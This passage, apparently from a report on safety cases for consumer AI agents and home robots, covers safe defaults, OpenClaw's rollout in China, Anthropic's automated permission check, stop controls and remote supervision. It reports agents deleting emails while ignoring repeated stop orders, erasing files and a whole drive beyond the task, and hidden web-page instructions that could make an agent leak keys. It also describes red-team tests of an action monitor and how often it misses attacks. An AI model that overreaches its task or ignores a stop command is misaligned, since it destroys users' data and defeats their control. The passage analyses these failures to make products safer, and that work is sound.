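Limits protect novices only while the limits are switched on, and novices often keep a product's default settings. A safety case therefore has to hold for a user who changes nothing and reads nothing. A reviewer can test this by unpacking the product, accepting every on-screen suggestion, starting work, and then checking which of the safeguards in the safety case are active.

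A spray drone passes this test for obstacle avoidance if it turns the feature on at every start. If it keeps the last setting instead, someone who buys it second-hand may unknowingly fly without obstacle avoidance. A robot mower could fail the test if its preset schedule starts at four in the afternoon, when children get home from school.

Makers can't choose every setting in advance, because only the customer knows where the lawn ends or which email account an agent should use. For these settings, the safe default is for the system to do nothing until someone supplies the missing information. Some people will abandon setup halfway, so a mower with only half a boundary must not start.

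### OpenClaw in China

In early 2026, large numbers of novices in China installed OpenClaw, an AI agent whose defaults suited experts. The programmer Peter Steinberger had released it as open-source software in November 2025. *‘Raise a lobster’* (Gordon, 2026) explains that the user connects OpenClaw to an AI company's model, and OpenClaw lets that model break a goal into steps, remember what it has done, and use the person's email, calendar and messaging apps.

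On February 5, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology warned that default or badly chosen settings left the OpenClaw agent vulnerable to cyberattacks and data leaks, CGTN (2026) reports. The ministry urged users to review permissions and block unnecessary access from the public internet. By then, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu were renting out servers to run the agent.

Demand for installation help kept growing. City News Service's *AI Agent Tool Goes Viral in China, Sparks US$36,000 Installation Boom* (2026) describes many people advertising installation on social media, at about 300 yuan (roughly $40) for remote help and 500 yuan for a visit. One claimed to have earned 260,000 yuan in a few days. A customer in Beijing paid 499 yuan for a visit that included connecting the agent to Feishu, an office messaging app, and GitHub, where programmers store code. The installer had no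 technical background but was getting several orders a day. In Hangzhou, three customers with no technical background hired another home installer within two days, according to KrASIA's *What is OpenClaw*.

Gordon reports that nearly 1,000 people queued outside Tencent's Shenzhen headquarters on a Friday in March, where company engineers installed OpenClaw for students, retirees and office workers, and that the city of Wuxi offered up to 5 million yuan for breakthroughs in robotics and industry that used it. By mid-March, China had 85,000 active copies and the United States had 48,900, according to SecurityScorecard figures in the Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s Platform Economy Is an AI Deployment Engine*.

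Meanwhile, the official warnings became sharper. On March 10, China's cyber emergency response team called OpenClaw's default security settings "extremely fragile" and warned that an attacker who got in could easily take full control. Jiang (2026) adds in *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw* that hidden instructions on a web page could make the agent reveal a user's keys. The next day, the ministry published "six dos and six don'ts". According to Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026), these included installing official updates, strictly limiting internet exposure and giving the agent only the privileges it needed.

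Soon people were paying to have OpenClaw removed. Cao and Jiang, in *China’s OpenClaw users paid to install viral AI agent*, found "uninstall OpenClaw" trending on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace, where one seller in Shanghai charged 299 yuan for removal and had completed more than ten orders. The Wire China reports that some users had received large bills after leaving their agents running. A consultant in Shanghai had asked QClaw, Tencent's tool for running OpenClaw, to sort some files into two folders, and it permanently erased dozens of documents, including client reports. Regulators also banned employees of government agencies and state-owned companies from deploying OpenClaw.

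The reports don't show how many installations went wrong. One seller removed the program about ten times, which is very few compared with 85,000 active copies, though many people could have removed it themselves.

### What each party could know

OpenClaw's developers knew what the defaults allowed. OpenClaw's security guide assumes "one trusted operator" and advises people to start with the smallest access that still works. It offers stricter settings to copy into a configuration file and a command that checks an installation for common mistakes. Anyone could download the program, so the developers could not know who was in charge of each copy. But once the queues were in the news, they could see that many users did not resemble the operator in the guide.

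Tencent's engineers met the novices in person and could have chosen stricter settings for them, but the engineers couldn't see which accounts the novices would later connect at home.

A paid installer knew the individual customer best, and sometimes connected the accounts. But an installer without a technical background probably couldn't tell whether the agent's administration page was open to the internet. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a search by Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, that quickly found hundreds of exposed pages. A stranger could use them to read passwords and months of private messages. The customer was also unlikely to notice the mistake, because an exposed agent still answers email as well as a secure one.

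The official warnings, which the customers could have read, advised using "least privilege" and choosing add-ons carefully. The first piece of advice helps only people who know which privileges the agent has, and the second helps only people who can recognise a bad add-on. The security firm Snyk found critical security problems in 13% of the add-ons on two popular sites, according to The Wire China. Even James Wilson, a technology editor who described himself to Krebs on Security as a relatively skilled practitioner, was not comfortable running these agents without first isolating them from the rest of the computer.

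About a month before the queues at Tencent, the authorities already knew that OpenClaw's default settings were weak, but they could not change them. Only the developers and the companies that packaged OpenClaw for sale or rent could make the settings safer for everyone at once.

### A safer default and its reversal

In a March 3 release, OpenClaw's developers limited new installations on a user's own machine to messaging tools unless the user chose otherwise. Until then, a new agent could run commands and change files from the start.

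CoClaw's *When OpenClaw Learned to Say 'No'* (2026), an article on an unofficial site, describes how people reacted when they asked the agent to read a file or run a command and it only talked about the task. Some complained that their agent had become a chatbot. They could restore the missing tools by changing one setting from "messaging" to "coding", but a new user would first have to learn that the setting existed.

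OpenClaw later made "coding" the default again. In late November 2026, according to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, the agent still ran commands on the user's computer without asking unless the user chose a stricter mode. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* confirms that sandboxing, which confines commands to an isolated space to limit the damage they can do, was off by default in September. The developers describe the lack of approval prompts as "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself".

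That choice is defensible for a single expert who has read the guide, but it fails the test for a retiree who got a copy from an engineer outside Tencent's offices. The March default would have come closer to passing, because an agent without file tools can't erase a consultant's reports, though it could still send a message to the wrong person. That default applied only to new installations, so it didn't help people who already had OpenClaw.

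### Anthropic's change of default

In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, instead of asking users to approve each action. In October, it said it would extend this default to most of its Claude apps on those plans the following week. When the check blocks an action, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

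The strongest evidence for the change is the study in which the check blocked 89% of dangerous commands and professional testers blocked 13.6%. Many users had also already weakened manual approval by writing rules that approved shell commands in advance. By June 2026, about 5% of active command-line users had approved every command, and another 43% had approved an interpreter such as Python, which has nearly the same effect because it can run almost any program. By then, 49.5% of users had at least one advance-approval rule, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. About 62% had bypassed prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

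A safety case from that period could have described the default accurately and still been wrong about how a large share of people used the product. If the trend continued, a figure measured in early June would also have been ten points too low by mid-August. Most of these users are presumably programmers. Office workers may never write a rule in a settings file, but they can still click "don't ask again".

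Users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in skill or in the work they were doing. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the system flagged in each group, which Anthropic doesn't report. Suppose 10 of 10,000 sessions in each mode involved serious harm, and the system flagged all 10. If it also flagged 150 harmless sessions under manual approval and 410 under the check, then serious harm would appear in 6.3% of flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% under the check, even though the two modes were equally safe.

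Before changing a default, a maker can easily get better evidence by giving the new default to a random half of its new customers. It should then count harm across all sessions in both groups, or a random sample of them, instead of only the flagged ones.

OpenClaw has a similar automated reviewer, but it is optional. *Safer Than YOLO* explains that OpenClaw's developers want to protect people "without taking away operator choice" and will consider making the reviewer a default if it proves useful. Users may accept an automated check more easily than they did the March restriction, because it interrupts them less and leaves the agent able to work.

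### Who can unlock riskier settings

Some people need more than a safe default allows, so the maker has to decide who can change that default. In a company, that can be an administrator. Anthropic lets administrators set Claude Code's default for their whole organisation, and one customer, Garner Health, used this to turn on the automated check for all 550 employees.

At home, the person who wants the riskier setting is usually the only one who can approve it. The maker can still restrict changes to the owner's account, so that a child or visitor can't make them. OpenClaw's guide warns that when several people can message one agent, each of them can tell it to do anything it has permission to do. A household robot that takes spoken orders from anyone in the room would have the same problem.

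The scope of each permission matters as much as who grants it. A Claude Code user who approves Python in advance may not realise how much that allows. OpenClaw's "Always allow here" button covers only the same command in the same folder, so a novice who misjudges it makes a smaller mistake.

A permission request may go unanswered because nobody is there. If a request to approve a command times out, OpenClaw blocks the command unless the user has changed that setting. Blocking is a good default for anything that can wait.

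### How much friction to add

An extra step before a risky setting gives people a chance to reconsider, but slows careful users down. An "Are you sure?" box adds little, because people learn to click through it. A better step requires information that the user can supply only by thinking about the hazard. For example, a drone could require its operator to mark every path by which a person might enter the field before turning off obstacle avoidance. An operator who can't do that should probably keep the feature on.

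Anthropic restricts a few actions more strictly. The check is designed never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave the automated mode or run the command themselves.

Anthropic reports that Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted the automated check because constant prompts were leading its engineers to bypass permission checks. The check has since blocked something in about 10% of the company's sessions.

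CoClaw recommends asking for a permission when the agent first needs it and explaining why in words the user understands. This would have spared OpenClaw's new users the confusion of having an agent that talked but did not act. But Yan's participants who waited to decide until the agent was working approved two-thirds of its overreach. Asking when the need arises is therefore safest for narrow permissions whose effects the user can reverse.

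### Updates that change settings after sale

*OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (Rudolph, 2026) reports that OpenClaw's developers shipped 106 releases in 230 days before their large August 2026 update. That is about one every two days, so a reviewer who spent two weeks on a safety case would finish about six releases behind. A maker that works at this pace needs an automated test that installs each release with its default settings and lists the active safeguards. A person then has to review the safety case only when the list or a safeguard changes.

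An update that loosens a default setting removes protection from people who didn't ask for the change, as when DJI replaced enforced no-fly zones with warnings. The maker should revise the safety case before it releases such an update, and let existing customers keep the old setting unless they choose the new one.

Tightening a default is usually safer but can break things people rely on. OpenClaw's August update cancelled "always allow" permissions that users had granted earlier, because those permissions were not limited to one folder. Users had to grant them again, although rules they had written by hand stayed in force. This protects people who have forgotten what they approved, but an overnight job that depended on an old permission may stop. Timing also matters for physical machines, because a robot that applies a lower force limit while lifting someone could drop them.

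Anthropic left more of its users' choices in place. It moved users who had never chosen a default to the automated check. Those who had chosen a different default might see a single question about switching, and Anthropic did not change settings that users had pinned. Claude Code ignores very broad allow-rules while the check is on, but keeps them in the settings file and applies them again if the user changes mode. The drawback is that users who had deliberately turned prompts off, and so had the least protection, could keep working that way.

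An update can improve a safeguard overall but weaken it in some cases. Apollo Research, a UK company that works on AI safety, attacked the automated check with invented examples, and Anthropic strengthened the check in response. Apollo then tested the new version on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Although this is a clear improvement on average, the maker should still check whether the new misses fall mostly on one kind of customer.

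### Installers and removal

Handing configuration to an installer helps only if the installer is competent. A mower maker that sells through dealers can train them and stop supplying those who do poor work. OpenClaw's developers had no such control over the freelancers in Beijing who installed it. A maker without that control should assume that the installer knows no more than the customer.

The developer can then build the product to check the installer's work. A mower can keep its blade off until it has completed a lap along its boundary wire. The householder still has to confirm that the wire is in the right place, since the mower could complete the lap even if the wire ran along the edge of a pond. An agent can inspect its own settings after setup and at regular intervals, and explain any problem in plain language. OpenClaw's checking command does some of this, but someone has to know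 that it exists and understand the results. Its automatic repairs cover only a few common faults.

An installer who connects a customer's accounts may learn the passwords or keep a way into the system. The maker can end the installer's access automatically when setup is complete and show the customer a list of everything the agent can now access. The maker should test the process by watching untrained people set up the product for strangers, then checking the resulting settings.

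Removal needs similar care. OpenClaw stores login details and conversation records in files on the user's computer. If someone deletes the program but leaves those files, other software may be able to read them. An email service may also keep accepting the agent's access key until someone cancels it there. A customer who pays 299 yuan for removal can't easily tell whether the seller deleted the files or cancelled the key, so the maker should provide a removal tool that deletes the files and lists any access the customer still has to cancel.

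### Laws that require safe defaults

The UK bans shared default passwords such as "admin" on internet-connected consumer products, even if the manual tells buyers to change them. Since April 29, 2024, makers have had to give each unit its own password or have the user choose one. In 2016, the Mirai malware had already taken over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and similar devices by trying a short list of factory passwords.

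This rule suits novices because it works for people who don't know the device has a password. It is also much easier to check than a general duty to be secure. However, it applies to physical products, so it would normally cover a robot mower with an app but not an agent that someone downloads onto a laptop.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, is broader and covers software too. It requires makers to supply products with a secure configuration by default and to let users reset them to their original state. Where automatic security updates are suitable, the maker must switch them on by default and provide an easy way to opt out. Under the adopted text, most of the Act's duties apply from December 11, 2027.

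The Act requires the maker to assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable use as well as those of the intended purpose. A company that named "one trusted operator" as its intended user would therefore struggle to defend a default that was unsafe for novices who could be expected to use the product. Most of these duties might not apply to OpenClaw, because the Act largely exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially and places lighter duties on organisations that support such projects. A company that sold its own version in the EU would probably have to comply in full.

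Both laws deal with cybersecurity, which is only part of what a safety case must cover. A mower with a unique password can still start when children are on the lawn, and an agent that resists every attacker can still erase files while sorting them. Standards for agents may go further. Cao and Jiang report that a research institute under China's industry ministry has begun work on requirements for products like OpenClaw, including that users can manage an agent's permissions and follow its actions.

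### The objection from skilled users

Skilled users may find it patronising to have to unlock functions on a machine they own. If they switch to a tool with fewer safeguards, a stricter default could increase total harm. Some evidence supports this worry. Gusto's engineers were drifting towards bypassing checks, drone pilots can get a pirated app that ignores no-fly zones, and OpenClaw's developers restored file tools for new users after complaints.

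Much less is known about how many people leave because of a strict default. CoClaw's article draws on public posts from only four days, and people who are content with a change seldom post about it. The article suggests that experienced users complained, changed the setting and carried on. The greater concern in the article was newcomers, who might conclude the agent could not do anything and never come back.

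Unlike a lock, a default is also something users can change. An expert can relax an overly strict default in a few minutes, but a novice may lose years of files to an overly loose one without ever learning that the setting existed.

Locking a setting so that nobody can change it needs a stronger justification than choosing its default. An owner has no good reason to keep a mower's blade turning while lifting the machine, so the maker can lock on the safeguard that stops the blade, with almost no downside for anyone. But tall weeds can give a farmer a good reason to turn off a drone's obstacle avoidance, so a temporary exception suits that setting better than a lock. The exception could last for a single flight over a field where the farmer has confirmed that nobody is present.

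## Stopping the system and supervising it for the user

Even a system with tight limits and safe defaults will sometimes do the wrong thing, and then somebody has to stop it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the Meta alignment director whose AI agent emptied an inbox, tried to stop the agent from a phone and failed.

### What went wrong in Yue's inbox

The agent was OpenClaw, running on a Mac mini and taking instructions through a messaging app. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts about it. Yue had told the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to wait for approval before acting. This had worked on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier conversation to make room for more text. The condensed version left out the instruction to wait.

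The rule about asking first existed only as a sentence in the conversation, so once compaction removed it, nothing prevented the agent from deleting emails. Yue's trial couldn't have revealed this, because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction. A useful trial of such a rule has to run until compaction happens, then check whether the agent still follows it.

A screenshot shows Yue asking at 6:00 p.m. what the agent was doing, then writing "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent kept issuing commands to clear out old messages. The agent stopped only when Yue killed all the processes on the computer, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. If it deleted 200 emails at a steady rate between 6:00 and 6:05, a working stop command at 6:01 would have saved 160 of them.

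In an older version of OpenClaw's documentation, the instruction for stopping the system was to send "/stop", so the software probably passed Yue's plain-English messages to the AI model as ordinary conversation instead of stopping. A later change to the code and documentation, *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, added everyday phrases that stop the system. The list of stop phrases in OpenClaw's *FAQ* now includes the exact wording of all three orders Yue sent.

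ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026) reports that Yue called the incident a "rookie mistake". But Yue had given a clear instruction and tried the agent on a test inbox first, and expertise could not make the stop command work. Expertise probably helped at the end, because Yue knew to go to the computer and kill the processes. A novice might have closed the messaging app on the phone and left the agent running.

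### Five requirements for a stop control

A stop control for novices has to be obvious, within reach, fast, and independent of the system it stops, and it has to leave that system in a safe state.

A control is "within reach" if the user can operate it from wherever they are when the trouble becomes visible. Yue had a phone nearby, but the only control that worked was on the Mac mini. If people can give an agent tasks from a phone, they need to be able to stop it from there too. GoClaw's *Panic Stop* describes another agent program that accepts its emergency word through a web page, Telegram or WhatsApp.

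A stop control is obvious if a frightened person can find and use it on the first try. OpenClaw recognizes 20 English stop phrases, but the phrase has to be the whole message, and "stop deleting my emails" is not one of them. If a stop button is always on the screen, users don't have to guess which words will work. Anyone nearby, including a child or a visitor, should be able to stop the system, though restarting it can require the owner.

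The stop control should be independent of the agent because people use it when the agent is already misbehaving. Under OpenClaw's instructions, the user ends a background process by asking the agent to kill it, which works only if the agent still obeys the user. A separate program that can end the agent's processes would be more reliable. It should also cancel the agent's access to email and other accounts, so that the account providers can refuse further commands even if the agent is still running somewhere.

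Even a fast control can't stop every failure. ICAEW reports that the founder of the car rental software company PocketOS was watching during the nine-second database deletion and could do nothing about it. In an even faster case, described in TMTPost's *Deleting Database and Emails* (2026), the developer Qu Jiangfeng asked Google's Antigravity to clean up some project folders. It mishandled a space in a folder's name and erased an entire drive in milliseconds, bypassing the Recycle Bin.

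Finally, the system has to stay stopped and leave its work in a usable condition. OpenClaw's stop command also clears queued messages and ends any sub-agents the run started, so the work doesn't continue elsewhere. According to GoClaw's documentation, its panic stop cannot affect network requests that the agent has already sent. The user therefore needs a list of what the agent changed or sent before it stopped.

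### A spray drone that stops responding

In May 2025, a spray drone in Tasmania stopped responding and crashed. The operator presumably had a controller in hand, but a stop button on it might have failed for the same reason the drone stopped responding. Aviation Safety Network doesn't record whether the fault was in the radio link, the flight computer or something else.

If only the radio link fails, the drone can still stop itself. Suppose it is flying at 6 metres a second, needs 9 metres to brake, and waits three seconds without a signal before reacting. It travels 18 metres while waiting, so it stops 27 metres from where it lost the signal. A shorter wait would reduce this distance, but the drone would then stop every time a tree briefly blocked the signal.

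The maker also has to decide what the drone does next. Hovering is unsafe because the battery will run out. Flying home may take the drone across a power line or a path. Landing on the spot is usually best over a crop with nobody in it, but not over a road. The software therefore needs to have data on what is below the drone before the drone loses contact, and it also has to shut off the spray.

If the flight computer has frozen, an emergency program on that computer may never run. A separate circuit with its own receiver could cut the motors instead. Ignoring air resistance, a drone flying at the same speed three metres up would then hit the ground about 0.8 seconds later and roughly 5 metres further on. That is less than its braking distance, but the drone could badly hurt anyone within those 5 metres. The smallholder therefore needs a large control that lands the drone and a protected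 one that cuts the motors as a last resort.

### A humanoid that falls when its power is cut

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes between cutting a machine's power immediately and bringing the machine to a controlled halt first. Either method can leave most factory machines in a safe state, but a two-legged robot that loses power while standing will probably fall.

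1X, a California robotics company, is preparing to sell a humanoid called NEO for home use. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) gives its weight as 30 kilograms, so a fall would release about half as much energy as a fall by a 60-kilogram robot of the same height. NEO's soft body should reduce injuries, but *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) notes that it sometimes falls over even when nobody has cut the power.

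A controlled halt would let the robot kneel or sit first, but kneeling depends on the motors and balance software, which may be what has gone wrong. The requirement for independence therefore conflicts with the requirement for a safe state.

A timer can reduce the conflict. When someone presses the button, a separate circuit gives the robot, say, two seconds to kneel, then cuts the power whether or not it has knelt. The robot has little distance left to fall if its software still works, and otherwise falls two seconds later than with an immediate cut. That delay could be harmful if an arm is crushing someone's hand, so the circuit should release the arms at once. But an arm that goes slack may drop a kettle, and one that locks when it loses power will keep its grip. The maker has to test the button in each of these situations.

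The robot should have a stop button that works from a safe distance, such as one on the wall or on a cord round the user's neck, because anyone reaching for a button on the robot's body would be standing where it may fall. A spoken "stop" is also useful for someone whose hands are trapped, but it relies on microphones and speech software that can fail along with the rest of the robot.

### Having the system pause itself

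All these controls work only if someone is present and notices the problem. When the householder is at work, the simplest substitute is for the system to pause if its confidence estimate falls below a set level.

According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), self-driving trucks made by the US company Aurora can ask a remote specialist for advice, for example about an unusual road closure. Aurora requires that the truck's safety not be affected if nobody answers, and the truck then carries out a manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. This is a good model for home robots and AI agents, because a pause that is safe only if someone replies quickly still relies on that person to keep the system safe.

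Self-pausing fails when the system is wrong but confident. Once Yue's agent had lost the instruction to wait, nothing about the task would have looked uncertain to it. The problem may be worse for robots in homes, where unusual situations are common. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026), Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit points to children, pets, clutter, changing light and half-hidden objects. Cass thinks humanoids are about a decade behind self-driving cars in the data systems needed to learn from such situations. As a data company, iMerit has an interest in that view, but it is plausible because self-driving cars have covered many millions of miles and home robots have hardly started.

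Before relying on a system to pause itself, the maker has to plant faults in realistic homes or inboxes and measure how often the system pauses before causing harm. The maker also has to count unnecessary pauses, because users will learn to dismiss them. If a fleet of robots would make 1,000 dangerous mistakes a year but pauses before 900 of them, a remote helper who only answers requests cannot prevent the other 100, because the robots never ask for help with those.

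### Having a second program check each action

An automated check examines each action, or the combined effect of many actions, and blocks those that break a rule or look dangerous. It can do this even when the system has no doubts about what it is doing. Anthropic's check caught 89% of the dangerous commands in the company's experiment, and much simpler checks can also prevent a lot of harm.

TMTPost suggests making agents show the full path of whatever they are about to delete and requiring confirmation for operations above a certain size. A rule that froze the mailbox after 20 unconfirmed deletions would have limited Yue's loss to 20 emails. In Qu's case, a program could have compared the command with the request and found that the target was a whole drive instead of folders inside it. But neither check would detect an agent deleting a single important email or sending a contract to the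 wrong client.

The maker needs evidence that the check catches the faults that actually occur in this product, and that one failure cannot disable both the system and the check. The rules should therefore be stored outside the AI model's conversation, where compaction can't remove them. If the check crashes, the agent should stop. A tester can confirm this by switching off the check during a task. A robot's checks on force and speed have to run on the robot, because the robot can crush a finger before a distant server replies.

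### A remote person in the home

A person may recognise a problem that no rule describes, and 1X plans to let owners of its NEO robot schedule a "1X Expert" to guide it through chores it doesn't know. Merritt describes employees doing this in virtual reality headsets, and says that remote operators controlled NEO for every task in a 2025 test by a Wall Street Journal reporter. The robot has probably improved since. In early November 2026, NEO was still on its way to customers, with home deliveries promised for that year (Koetsier, *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, 2026). OODA Loop reports that 1X had not specified which functions would work without human help at launch.

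A remote expert who connects by appointment to fold laundry is doing a chore, not supervising the robot. If NEO tidies a room by itself the next afternoon, nobody may be watching. The safety case can count remote staff as a safeguard only for the hours and tasks in which they are on duty and able to stop the robot.

Remote help also lets a stranger see and hear inside the home through the robot during a session, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*, although owners can opt out of some data collection. DroneXL reports that 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told the Wall Street Journal, "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better". 1X promises rooms that the robot will never enter and software that can blur people's faces, according to The Robot Report. Robots in Life's *1X NEO by 1X Technologies*, an unofficial guide, says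 that the owner has to approve each remote session.

Some of these privacy measures make supervision harder. If a robot gets stuck on top of a toy while its owner is on a plane, an operator who needs the owner's approval can't help. Blurring may hide the expression of a child who is frightened or in pain. The maker could allow emergency access that sends only a low-resolution image, sounds an alert in the room and leaves a record for the owner. It would then have to test whether operators can recognise an emergency from that image.

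The owner's approval of remote access also doesn't mean that a guest or a cleaner has agreed to it. A light on the robot could show them that someone is watching, and they should be able to end the session with the stop button. A safety case can't assume that owners will leave remote access switched on, although many customers may not mind it. Kyle Vogt, who is developing home robots at The Bot Company, has pointed out that people sometimes accept privacy tradeoffs more readily than expected, and The Robot Report gives Airbnb and Uber as examples.

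### Advice for robotaxis

Robotaxi companies have more experience of remote help. Waymo, the largest in the US, doesn't have people watching its cars continuously. When the software meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to a pool of remote agents, and the car can use or reject the answer. According to Waymo's letter to US senator Edward Markey, published with Interiano's, the car keeps driving while it waits and resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers.

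This arrangement avoids the boredom that Bainbridge described, because agents work on one question after another instead of watching a car that is driving normally. It also limits what a mistaken agent or an intruder can do. But it does not replace monitoring, because a car that makes a mistake with high confidence won't send a request, so no agent will check it.

Remote driving is different because the person controls the vehicle directly. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, compares seven companies and reports that Tesla's remote staff can drive its cars at up to 10 miles an hour. NEO's experts are more like these drivers than like Waymo's advisers.

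All seven companies told the senator's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on wrong information from a remote agent. This incident disproves any claim that the car always catches such errors, though it can't show how often the car misses them. A company that also argues that its home robot will ignore dangerous advice should have testers deliberately give the robot bad advice and count how often it refuses.

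### Delay and lost connections

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 to those abroad. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and says that nobody has established the equivalent figure for advice. A median also doesn't show how long the worst delays are. May Mobility, another robotaxi company, reported typical delays of 100 to 140 milliseconds but a worst case of 500.

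When a remote operator controls a home robot directly, a delay of 250 milliseconds each way adds half a second to the operator's reaction time. If the operator takes one second to react, a robot walking at one metre a second covers 1.5 metres before it starts to stop. That may be tolerable in an empty hallway, but a toppling robot can hit the floor in little more than a second. The operator therefore can't be the safeguard against falls, and the robot's own balance and force limits have to work without help from the operator.

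A connection can also fail altogether. When this happens, Waymo's cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. A home robot might lose its operator while holding a hot pan, so it must be able to put the pan down by itself, or the maker must exclude hot pans from remotely controlled work. NEO has both Wi-Fi and 5G, which helps if the home router fails, but may not help in a basement with no mobile signal. Many farms also lack a mobile signal, so a remote person is a poor safeguard for a spray drone unless the maker has checked coverage over the whole field.

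### How many people the service needs

Suppose a maker has 1,000 robots at work, and each needs three minutes of help once every five hours. That makes 200 requests and 600 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep 10 people fully busy.

Ten people are not enough, however, because requests arrive unevenly. There may be none in one minute and eight in another, and staff who are always busy can't clear a backlog. Engineers estimate waiting times with the Erlang C formula, which assumes that requests arrive at random, vary in length and go to the next free person.

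| People on duty | Requests that have to wait | Requests that wait over a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 68% | 49% |
| 12 | 45% | 23% |
| 15 | 10% | 2% |

Fifteen people might therefore be acceptable if the robot can wait safely for a minute. Covering 15 positions day and night takes about 72 employees working 35 hours a week. At $30 per hour of work, the service would cost about $330 per robot per month, two-thirds of NEO's rental price. A maker under financial pressure will be tempted to reduce the service.

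The formula doesn't cover predictable peaks. If requests double when users get home in the evening, 400 arrive every hour, but the 15 people can handle only 300. After an hour, 100 robots are waiting, and the last of them will wait about 20 minutes. The delay is worse when many requests have the same cause. If an internet failure ends and all 1,000 robots ask for help at the same moment, the 15 people need more than three hours to answer them all.

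Waymo had a problem of this kind in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights. Its cars sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog formed, and some cars held up traffic. The maker of a home robot therefore needs to test the service with a simulated surge of requests, and show that a robot stays safe while waiting for hours.

Larger services need fewer people per robot because random peaks in requests partly cancel out. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* reports that the factory aims to build 10,000 robots in its first year. At the same rate of requests per robot, that many robots would need roughly 115 people on duty, rather than 150, for 90% of requests to be answered without waiting.

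No one outside the robotaxi companies can check these assumptions against real request rates, because all seven companies refused to disclose their rates to Markey's office. Waymo does report that it has about 70 agents on duty at any time and provides over 400,000 rides a week, so its agents could spend less than two minutes on each ride on average, even if they were never idle. Waymo also says that its cars need help less often per mile as the software improves. A new home robot has no such record, so its maker should start with a small fleet and generous staffing, and measure how often the robots need help before selling more.

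Staff also have to be able to do the job. Waymo certifies its agents for each type of request and retrains them every six months. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts with breaks away from their desks, and can report fatigue without penalty. The maker of a home robot would need to time its operators on staged emergencies near the end of a shift, including some in homes they have never seen.

### When the maker ends the service

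A householder may keep a robot for ten years, but the maker could close down or cancel the service after two. The user would then lose the remote staff and any automated check that runs on the maker's servers. The robot might still pause when unsure, but no staff would be there to respond.

This has already happened with a simpler product, an $800 companion robot for children called Moxie. In December 2024, its maker, the US company Embodied, announced that it was closing and that Moxie would stop working without the company's servers. Embodied later released software that let owners run a replacement server. That was a reasonable solution for a small robot that mainly talks. For a robot that can lift 68 kilograms, a replacement server run by the owner could restore the robot's functions without the trained people who made some of them safe.

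The safety case should therefore list every safeguard that depends on the maker's staff or servers, and specify what the robot may do without each one. After the service ends, NEO might still answer questions and turn off lights, but refuse chores that its safety case allowed only with a remote operator. The stop button and force limits must keep working without an internet connection or a subscription. Shutting the robot down completely can also be unsafe, because a disabled owner may rely on it to fetch medicine or open the door.

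Owners also need time to make other arrangements. At $330 per robot per month, six months of continued service for 1,000 robots would cost about $2 million. A company running out of money is unlikely to have that much, so the maker would have to set it aside while sales are good or arrange in advance for another firm to take over.

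## Testing with novices and monitoring after sale

A finished product can fail when a novice first uses it, even if every safeguard has passed its own test. The maker therefore has to test the whole product with people like its buyers and keep collecting evidence after the sale. Medical regulators have long experience of this because they often have to decide whether the public can safely use something that previously needed a doctor, pharmacist or paramedic.

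### Sixth-graders with a defibrillator

An automated external defibrillator (AED) gives an electric shock to someone whose heart has gone into a chaotic rhythm and stopped pumping blood. In *Comparison of Naive Sixth-Grade Children With Trained Professionals in the Use of an Automated External Defibrillator*, Gundry and colleagues (1999) timed 15 schoolchildren and 22 emergency medical technicians and paramedics in a mock rescue on a manikin. The children took an average of 90 seconds to deliver a shock, and the professionals took 67. All the children put the pads in acceptable places and kept clear of the manikin during the shock. CBS News reported that the children received brief instructions on removing and placing the pads.

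The children did well because the AED did the hardest parts of the job. The operator of a manual defibrillator has to read the heart's electrical trace, decide whether a shock would help and choose how strong to make it. The AED did all of this, so the children only had to attach two pads, stand back and press a button when a recorded voice told them to.

The researchers had also decided for the participants that the "patient" needed help. In a real emergency, a bystander has to recognise a cardiac arrest and be willing to act. Harvard Health's *Let's put the "public" in public defibrillation* describes a survey of 1,000 adults at Amsterdam's central station, in which more than half said they would not use a nearby defibrillator on someone who collapsed. A mock rescue can't reveal that reluctance, because everyone in it has already agreed to take part.

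### Selling the device without a prescription

In September 2004, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed Philips to sell its HeartStart home defibrillator without a prescription. Innolitics, a consultancy, has republished Philips's public summary of the evidence as *PHILIPS HEARTSTART HOME DEFIBRILLATOR, MODEL M5068A (K040904)*.

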